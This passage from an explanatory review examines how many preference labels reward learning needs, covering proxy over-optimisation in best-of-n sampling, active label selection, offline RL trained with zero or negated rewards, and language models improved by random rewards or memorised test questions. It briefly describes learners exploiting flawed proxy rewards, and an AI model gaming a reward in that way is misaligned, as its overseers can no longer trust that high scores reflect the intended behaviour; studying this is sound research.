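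One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the original model by a KL distance of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that distance, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon over-optimisation starts to lower it. The score peaks at α²/4β, when *d* = α/2β.

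The formula implies that the same two label counts can give a flat curve or a steep one, depending on how hard the experimenter optimises. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 for two proxies, while β is 0.25 for the one trained on few labels and 0.20 for the one trained on many. At *d* = 0.5, roughly the best of two answers, the gold scores are 0.44 and 0.45. At *d* = 3, roughly the best of 22,000, they are 0.75 and 1.20. A laboratory that tested only light optimisation would wrongly conclude that the extra labels made almost no difference.

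In the experiments, more labels raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the labels, and optimising against them achieved little. An ablation from 2,000 labels down to 200 would therefore have given a flat curve near the lowest score.

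### A curve that bends without a simple target

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the number of labels. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has its own reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons therefore carry no information about answers outside the compared pairs. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so the most a learner can hope for is to find the best of those. Taking the highest of many normal draws gains surprisingly little from extra draws, and the average gain over the original model is at most

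$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

*K* is the permitted KL distance from the original model, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 3.7σ for 500 comparisons, 4.3σ for 5,000 and 4.8σ for 50,000, so a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by 29 per cent.

The target in this model is about as complex as a target can be, because each answer's reward is a separate random number. No rule shorter than the full list describes the rewards, and no pretraining supplies the list. The curve still flattens, because the best of 100,000 answers is not much better than the best of 1,000. Diminishing returns in reward are therefore weak evidence that an objective is simple.

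Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy and 600 to 300,000 noiseless comparisons, the square root of ln *M* accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln *M* and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. Both logarithmic curves never stop rising, although they look flat on a linear axis after the first few tens of thousands of labels.

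For each proxy, the researchers chose the *n* in best-of-*n* that gave the highest gold reward. A laboratory with only a few hundred labels has no gold model for deciding when to stop optimising, so it could lose more from having few labels than this curve suggests.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Experimenters can also try to get more out of each label by choosing which pairs to label, which is called active selection. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

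*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for choosing which answers to label, using about 60,000 prompts. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and most of the methods picked two of the answers for labelling. Some methods used a reward model's predicted scores and the uncertainty in those scores. Another language model, rather than a person, marked each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average was labelled as preferred, so each label summarises eight marks.

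The researchers used each set of pairs twice. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat. Separately, they trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The starting scores were 0.506 and 0.290, and the full sets of pairs brought these gains:

| How the method chose the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
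|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model's answer over small one's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With pairs that had a large predicted gap, 5,000 to 10,000 labels were enough for the fine-tuned model to beat models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The reward model improved more gradually, taking about 40,000 selected pairs to match the score from the complete dataset without active selection. The same labeling procedure thus produced one curve that flattened early and another that kept rising for at least four times as many labels.

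The last row of the table suggests why the fine-tuned model needed so few labels. DeltaQwen pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It uses no judgements of answers, yet it had the highest average gain for the fine-tuned model. Knowing which model was larger was apparently enough to produce most of the improvement measured by these four tests. However, DeltaQwen's lead came mainly from the chat test, and its performance dropped considerably when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods. It also produced by far the worst reward model in the table, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in its pairs.

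When there are very few labels, selecting them deliberately can give worse results than choosing at random. *Towards Spec Learning* picked 20 pairs at random, by the quality of the preferred answer, or by the gap in quality between the two answers. When the system turned the pairs into a prose description of how to behave, random choice gave the highest average win rate over five datasets, at 0.70, while pairs with a large gap gave 0.58. When it wrote a numbered list of rules instead, pairs with a small gap did best, at 0.58, and random choice gave 0.47. The format of the write-up therefore mattered about as much as the choice of pairs.

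### Faults that flatten or tilt a curve

In the larger studies, each additional label tends to help less than the one before, but the studies disagree about where learning begins. Gao and colleagues found almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons, while a smooth curve fits the results of Aouad and colleagues from 600 upwards, and the simulated robots did well with 700. The learners, targets and tests all differ, so there is probably no general minimum. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the experimenters built the curves.

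Runs with more labels often train for longer. Aouad and colleagues made one pass through the data with 600 comparisons in each update, so their smallest run had one update and their largest had 500. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts also rose, from 2 to 1,000. Longer training and more varied prompts could therefore explain part of the rise. When Gao and colleagues tested the effect of training length, four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score. Their threshold is therefore unlikely to have come from too few updates.

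Labels can also change in quality as they accumulate. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to draw floor plans for apartment buildings. Architects rated and ranked four plans for each building and corrected the best one. The researchers collected this feedback in rounds and improved the model between rounds, then retrained it on the first 1,500 examples, the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. They warn that this mixes the effect of more data with the effect of later data, because later examples came from correcting a better model's plans. Random subsets of the final 9,000 would have kept the proportions of early and late examples roughly constant.

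Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues conclude that the gains diminish as the dataset grows. But they also report that the largest gains came from the increases to 3,000 and to 9,000 examples, and the curve ends at 9,000, so it is hard to say that it had flattened for buildings from real cities. On synthetic buildings like those in the model's pretraining, performance levelled off earlier, as one would expect if pretraining had already supplied much of the information.

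Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiments compared two ways of collecting 60,000 labels. One model's labels came from its own outputs as it improved, and the other's all came from the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the first model in 64 per cent of cases on Reddit and 65 per cent on news. On news, changing the source of the labels had about as large an effect as doubling their number, since labellers preferred a model with 60,000 labels to one with 30,000 in 62 per cent of cases. With so few training runs, either difference could be partly noise.

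Small studies are particularly hard to interpret when they have too few repetitions. In *Towards Spec Learning*, the win rate on the factual humility dataset is 0.93 with 20 pairs and 0.27 with 30. The standard error with 100 test instructions is at most 0.05, so the choice of test questions cannot explain the drop. An unlucky draw of pairs or an unlucky written specification could, but the sweep gives only one result for each dataset and size. Replacing one judging model with another, with 20 pairs and the same settings, also changed the win rate from 0.93 to 0.68 on factual humility and from 0.29 to 0.58 on general helpfulness. Both changes are much larger than any movement in the average win rate over the sweep.

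A curve can also look flat because its smallest label count is too high. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of comparisons. At that rate, going from 50,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add about 0.4 points, so an experimenter who sampled only that range would see a flat line even though the reward model was still improving at the same rate.

### Human input outside the label count

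Instructions to labellers are easy to overlook because a count of comparisons doesn't include them. On a simulated task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked much better than the program's error-free ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to an instruction to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". The true reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but the human preference was more useful. Ziegler and colleagues also gave their labelling company written instructions, along with about 100 example comparisons they had labelled themselves.

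Counting only comparison labels can also leave out a much larger amount of human input in the form of demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues started their reward models from a language model already trained on Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote them. The training set had about 117,000 of these summaries, while the comparison dataset they released had 64,832 comparisons. Every point on their label curve, including the one with the fewest comparisons, came from a model that had first been trained on all those summaries.

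The floor-plan experiments allow a rough comparison between kinds of human input. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues wrote rules that check a plan automatically, for instance that rooms do not overlap and that there is a suitable number of corridors. On buildings from real cities, they counted how often at least one of five plans passed every check:

- The pretrained model succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time.
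- Fine-tuning on the architects' corrected plans raised this to 73.9 per cent.
- Reinforcement learning with the written rules as the reward raised it to 92.5 per cent.
- Adding a reward model trained on the architects' rankings, which made up 90,000 preference pairs, raised it to 94.0 per cent.

Removing only the preference pairs would probably produce an almost flat label-ablation curve on this test. Much of the training signal came from the rules, and the test checks those same rules, so it measures little of what the model learned about good architecture from the preference pairs.

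Counting labels also gives an expert's label and a hurried one equal weight. On Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers 46 per cent of the time when choosing among four texts, where chance would give 25 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with theirs 77 per cent of the time when choosing between two, where chance would give 50 per cent. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, that is an improvement from 28 to 54 per cent. To achieve it, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They report that this took thousands of labeller hours and significant researcher time.

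Better labels can reduce the number needed without reducing the total information they provide. A choice between two options that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries up to 0.53 bits, about four and a half times the maximum at a 30 per cent error rate. A thousand labels at the lower error rate can therefore provide as much information as about 4,500 at the higher rate. A laboratory that replaces crowd workers with specialists and then needs only a quarter as many labels may have learned nothing about how much human input the objective requires, because each specialist label carries about four times as much information.

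## Offline reinforcement learning with zero, constant or wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recordings alone. It cannot practise as it learns, unlike the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained. The recordings list the situation at each step, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. They may come from an expert, a half-trained controller or a program that acts at random.

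Offline reinforcement learning allows an unusually clean control, because an experimenter can keep every recording and replace only the rewards, for instance with zeros. The learner cannot explore to make up for the lost rewards, so anything the new policy does well comes from the recordings and the algorithm. If human labels would have supplied the reward, this run is the zero-label baseline, and a high score is evidence of a strong data prior.

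### Seventeen tasks without their rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this control on 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of recordings from simulated robots, mazes and road traffic. They trained policies with the true reward, with zeros, and with a constant equal to the average reward in the recordings. They used four algorithms and averaged over three seeds. Their degradation percentage expresses how much a policy loses without the true reward:

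$$D = \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, R),\ 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, R)} \times 100\%.$$

*G* is the score after training with the true reward, *A* with the average reward and *Z* with zeros. *R* comes from a column headed "random". *R* is the same for every set of HalfCheetah recordings, so it is probably the score of a policy that acts at random, not of one trained on random rewards.

In Maze2D-umaze, the policy steers a ball to a fixed spot in a small maze. The true reward gives 104.4, the best baseline 56.5 and the worst 49.5, so the degradation is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3 per cent. In HalfCheetah-medium, a two-legged robot has to run forward as fast as it can, and the recordings come from a moderately good controller. There the degradation is (4,096.0 − 3,984.4)/(4,096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5 per cent. These are scores for Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), the algorithm in the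 main results:

| Recordings | True reward | Zeros | Average reward | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

Only five of the 17 tasks reached 20 per cent, the researchers' threshold for a task where the reward matters. The percentages are sensitive to the formula. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, divided the same loss by the size of *G* alone, which gives 45.9 per cent for Maze2D-umaze and 2.7 per cent for HalfCheetah-medium. For HalfCheetah-random it gives 539.1 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent under the later formula.

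A degradation of zero can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. On the expert recordings of HalfCheetah, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward, far below its 4,096.0 on the mediocre recordings. The scores of another algorithm, BEAR, are better evidence that the reward was redundant. On the expert recordings, it scored 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with a constant one.

The result depends on the algorithm as well as the recordings. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with zeros. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) scored 5,603 and −512 on the same recordings, so AWR's small drop doesn't show that the task needs no reward. AWR's scores were close together partly because it got less out of the true reward.

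### When copying is enough

AWR is simple enough to show what happens when the reward disappears. It trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions, and gives each action the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here *R*_{s,a} is the total reward that followed action *a* in the recording, *V*(*s*) is the algorithm's estimate of the total reward from situation *s*, and λ sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. If every reward is zero, both totals are zero and every weight is 1. The policy then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is known as behavioural cloning. If the recorded actions came from an expert and the copying works, the policy behaves like the expert.

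The maze recordings show the ball travelling to one random destination after another. They include the moves needed to reach the target, but also moves toward other destinations, so a policy that copies them all will wander. Shin and colleagues conclude that rewards matter most when the recordings are random or cover many tasks.

A constant reward can be informative. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose recordings end when it falls. If each step earns the same positive reward, longer recordings have higher totals, so AWR favours the actions that kept the robot upright. Shin and colleagues say such endings leak information. This probably explains the last row of the table, where the constant did slightly better than the true reward and zeros did far worse. The formula uses the best baseline, so it gives a degradation of 0.0 per cent, whereas comparing with zeros alone would give about 90 per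 cent.

### What a few labels added

Shin and colleagues then trained reward models on preferences between pairs of short clips, which a program labelled according to the true reward. They replaced the true reward in the recordings with the learned one. In the runs described here, the learner selected clips for labelling on which several reward networks disagreed.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward gives 100, the policy for Maze2D-umaze reached 93.5 with at most 15 labels. The policy for HalfCheetah-medium reached 103.0 in a procedure that began with 50 labels and added 10 per round. The best trivial reward scores about 13 in the maze and 97 in HalfCheetah-medium, so the labels added about 81 points in the maze and about 5.5 in HalfCheetah-medium. With three seeds, the smaller gain could be noise. A chart of only the labeled results would leave out this difference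 and suggest that a few labels are enough for both tasks.

HalfCheetah is also a poor task for comparing ways of choosing which pairs to label. Five methods scored between 94.4 and 103.0 on it, and the lowest score was below that of the constant reward. In the maze, the same five ranged from 61.3 to 93.5.

### Tasks that the recordings leave open

To make the reward matter, Shin and colleagues designed tasks for which no recording shows the complete behaviour. In one maze, the robot had to reach its goal without entering a region in the middle, and it learned the detour from 25 actively chosen comparisons. In an open maze, the recordings showed only trips between random points. The researchers used these recordings to teach policies to circle in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a 2 or a Z, which required joining pieces of different trips.

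They also recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long. From the same recordings they trained three policies, and counted the steps on which each did what the labels asked for:

- Balancing the pole rose from 23 steps per run in the recordings to 111.
- Spinning it clockwise rose from 71 steps to 128.
- Spinning it anticlockwise rose from 72 steps to 190.

The baseline here is the recordings rather than a policy trained on zero rewards. The two spinning tasks still provide a control, because they share the same recordings but have opposite targets. A learner that ignored the reward would produce the same policy for both tasks and could not do well on both.

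In a pilot study with real human labels, six people each answered 100 comparisons about a goal in the medium-sized maze, and each training run used 15 of the answers. The policy trained on answers actively chosen from the combined pool scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Runs that used only one person's answers averaged 117.3. In the same maze, the trivial rewards had scored at most 34.5 and the random policy 44.8. All six participants also successfully taught the circling behaviour.

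There were only six participants, but the gap is large. Here a small number of labels did convey the target, though it was a simple target, just one location in a maze. The recordings still contributed a great deal, because the policy had no other information about how to move.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many cases where a policy trained without a useful reward did better than its recordings, which copying cannot explain. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward, which penalizes the robot for doing its task. They tested five algorithms on 15 sets of D4RL recordings and 15 robot-arm tasks, with ten seeds each. The scores below are for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be cautious about anything the recordings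 don't cover. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Recordings | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zeros | Random rewards | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

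On Hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards beat both the true reward and behavioural cloning. The robot also stayed upright longer. With zero rewards, it lasted almost the full 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for the true reward and 457 in the recordings. When a robot arm had to reach for a point, ATAC succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the true reward and 81 per cent with its negative, compared with 59 per cent for behavioural cloning.

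Li and colleagues explain these results by combining a property of the algorithms with a property of the recordings. An offline learner cannot test actions that were not recorded, and a wrong guess about their effects could be disastrous. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions and situations outside the recordings. A pessimistic policy avoids actions that would lead to unrecorded situations, even many steps later. This avoidance is the "survival instinct" in the paper's title.

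The effect of that caution depends on the recordings. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the policy can stay within the recorded data for a long time only by staying upright. In Hopper-medium, the recorded ways of staying upright are mostly ways of hopping forward, so the reward only affects which of these behaviours the policy learns, and nearly all of them are good.

This can work even when the reward is negative. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. Hopping forever then yields a total of −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. Falling after ten steps yields only −9.6 up to the fall, so a learner that values what comes afterwards at zero should fall as soon as possible. A pessimistic learner might value the unrecorded aftermath at −200. The total for falling after ten steps is then −9.6 − 0.904 × 200, or about −190, so hopping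 is better.

Behavioural cloning does not account for later outcomes in this way. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because it also copied moves from the recordings that ended badly.

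### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that a learner with the wrong reward will do nearly as well as the best policy, and will rarely leave recorded territory, if certain conditions hold. Apart from technical assumptions, these are:

- The recordings include every situation and action that the best policy would encounter or use.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The recordings have a "positive bias". Any policy that stays in recorded territory and scores nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward must also do well on the true reward.

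Recordings of an optimal policy satisfy the third condition for any reward, because an agent can stay within the recorded states and actions only by following that policy. Recordings of worse policies can also satisfy it if the longer recordings show better behavior.

The third condition arguably assumes most of the conclusion, since it requires the surviving policies to be good. The theorem explains how pessimism removes the other policies, but an experimenter can't use it to determine whether a particular dataset has the bias. To check, Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards and measuring the result. They estimate the bias by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score obtained this way. If the best score is 100, the ATAC results give estimates of about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay.

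With the same robot and the same true reward, training thus needed no useful reward on one set of recordings but clearly needed one on the other. The simplicity of the target cannot explain this difference, because the target did not change. The replay recordings come from many different policies, so they contain more ways to survive, including poor ones. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied recordings can worsen performance when a good reward is unavailable, although the variety allows a better policy when the reward is right.

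HalfCheetah also fits the explanation. Its recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. On HalfCheetah-medium, wrong rewards did about as well as behavioural cloning. On the mixture of medium and expert recordings, ATAC did much worse with wrong rewards than with the true reward. The choice of algorithm still matters, since CQL's score fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on recordings of a two-legged walker when zeros replaced the true reward.

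These experiments still used some human knowledge after the true rewards were removed. Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which Hopper or the walker fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as behavior covered by the data. For the robot arm, they ended each recording at success and marked that ending as final. They note that the original recordings, which all last 500 steps, generally have no positive bias. For each dataset and type of reward, they also chose ATAC's degree of pessimism from four settings by comparing scores on the true task. This choice carries at most two bits of information about the true reward, which the experiment was supposed to remove.

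The data prior can also work against the labels. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favour behaviour the user does not want, even the correct reward may fail to produce the right policy. They give social biases as an example and say that relabelling the same data with a different reward cannot easily correct them.

### Later use of the control

Researchers who study preference learning have since used these checks to choose their tasks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each dataset with zero, random and negated rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable if a wrong reward scores well. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets chosen because random or constant rewards fail on them. It plots success against the number of preference labels, and a flat stretch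 on such datasets is much harder to attribute to the recordings. The main experiments in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) use 2,000 preference pairs with recordings of an agent that explored without a task reward. Such recordings should favour no particular target, much like the trips between random points in the maze.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead report scores for all-zero rewards and for the true reward alongside their own results on each of 12 D4RL tasks. They tested five ways of learning a reward from 60 preference comparisons. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted new preferences, yet the policies trained on them performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik note that other researchers have also found that reward-model accuracy predicts policy performance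 poorly. On tasks where all-zero rewards already score well, the recorded data probably also help explain why the policies performed similarly.

### Systems that gather their own data

Much of this mechanism disappears when a system explores for itself. A robot that learns by trial and error can try unrecorded actions and see what happens, so it has no general reason to stay near recorded behaviour. If the reward is wrong, it can search widely for ways to exploit the error. Li and colleagues say that such a learner needs a reward that is right everywhere it might go, whereas an offline learner only needs one that correctly ranks the policies within its recordings.

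Information in the task can still replace a reward. Shin and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Freire and colleagues that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard benchmarks, even when the learner explores. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a reward of +1 per step gives the robot a higher total for staying upright. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robot tasks, which makes their result with 700 comparisons more convincing.

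RLHF for language models falls between online and offline RL. The model writes new answers, but the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model, much as pessimism keeps an offline learner close to its recorded data. But in theory, a constant reward with a KL penalty leaves the starting model unchanged, while ATAC trained with zero rewards went well beyond the behavior in its data. So if a language model improves when trained on random rewards, something other than the optimum of that objective must help explain the improvement.

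## Language models trained on random or incorrect rewards

Some language models improve with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points by rewarding each answer at random, with 50% probability. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. On this test, most of the improvement apparently required no information about which answers were right.

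The method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question, and a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. RLVR uses no reward model or human judge.

These experiments remove an answer key, not human preferences, so they provide only limited evidence about preference labels. A capable model can derive the answer to a mathematics problem from the question alone, but a prompt doesn't determine which of two polite refusals a laboratory would prefer. A model can predict that preference only if pretraining happened to favour the same choice.

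### What a coin toss does to the model

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm turns each reward *r_i* into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S}.$$

Here *r̄* and *S* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The update makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This favours correct answers when the rewards come from an answer key, and randomly chosen answers when they come from coin tosses. If all four tosses match, which happens one time in eight, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect.

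For any given group of answers, swapping heads and tails reverses the update, and both outcomes are equally likely. The average update is therefore zero, but individual updates are not, so the model drifts. This drift can change the model's average behaviour. For example, if a score is the square of a quantity that starts at zero, a step of either +1 or −1 raises the score to 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spread of these random updates depends on the model and its prompts, since both affect which answers the model writes.

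GRPO also has a clipping rule, which may give the drift a direction. Let ρ be a word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each word, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\},$$

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits, and ε is often 0.2. Once a word's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. After a fall of more than 20 per cent, the opposite is true. With random rewards, clipping therefore tends to return words to their earlier probabilities.

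Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that very likely words are an exception. A word with a probability of 0.5 can hit either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A word at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. Clipping could therefore raise the probability of whatever the model was already likely to write.

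### The gains on MATH-500

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics. It scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained it on other problems with several kinds of reward:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
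| Incorrect | Matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Of these rewards, only the coin toss is trivial. The incorrect reward still carries information, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones and the model has to finish its reasoning to match them. The format reward teaches the model to present a final answer in the expected form.

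The gains from poor rewards mostly did not carry over from Qwen to other model families. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 per cent and improved substantially only with the correct reward. Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. How much this kind of training seems to need an answer key therefore depends on which model a researcher tests. The models were all given the same test, so the simplicity of the target cannot explain the difference.

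The gains were also smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Habits and prompts

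Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before the extra training, the model did so in 65.0 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3 per cent of the total gain came from questions where the model switched from prose to code.

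Writing code does not in itself make a model more accurate. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its answers, but only 39.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 61.5 per cent of its answers without code. In the training runs that improved this model, nearly all of the gain came from questions where it stopped using code.

Code also explains only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward still produced about the same gain on MATH-500.

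Changing the prompt can produce much of the gain without any training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports a 19.4-point gain from an irrelevant prompt, and the paper describes a prompt made of meaningless placeholder text. Wu and colleagues found that the model scored 50.6 per cent with its official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, and 72.2 per cent without it.

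Testing the untrained model without the template changes the zero-label baseline. Training on random rewards brought the model to 70.8 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template, while training on correct rewards brought it to 78.5 per cent, about six points above. The comparison is rough because the two studies' test settings may differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the original gain came from undoing the effects of an unhelpful prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with ordinary prompting before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

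### Memorised test questions

A good prompt could help a model reason or help it recall an answer it has already seen. Wu and colleagues looked for test-set contamination by giving models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent.

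The researchers repeated this test with a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2 per cent correctly. The low answer rate is weak evidence by itself because the model solved only 7 per cent of these problems when given the full text. The completion rate is stronger evidence because completing a question word for word does not require the ability to solve it.

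The results show that the model had been trained on many of the test questions, but they do not show that memory accounts for all of its correct answers. Shao and colleagues report that it kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, which would have made memorised answers wrong. However, it stopped using code when they retold the same problems as a different story. It may have learned methods that it applies only to questions with familiar wording.

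*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, by Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), looks for memorisation inside the model. According to Mao and colleagues, it used partial questions and direct changes to the model's internal activity, including "activation patching", which copies activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. Yan and colleagues conclude that middle layers, which they call the Functional Anchor, retrieve memorised answers, and that later layers, the Structural Adapter, adapt to what the middle layers retrieve.

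Yan and colleagues chose questions for these tests by treating any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But a model can also go from wrong to right just by learning to format its answers properly. The layer experiments may show how the model recalls particular answers, but this selection rule can't show what share of the improvement comes from memory. The researchers also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attribute to better formatting or unused ability.

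### Fresh arithmetic problems

To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate a new set of arithmetic problems, RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for testing.

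Many of the answers have long decimals, so the model would rarely have earned a reward for an exact match. The correct reward in this experiment therefore gives partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the right answer, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

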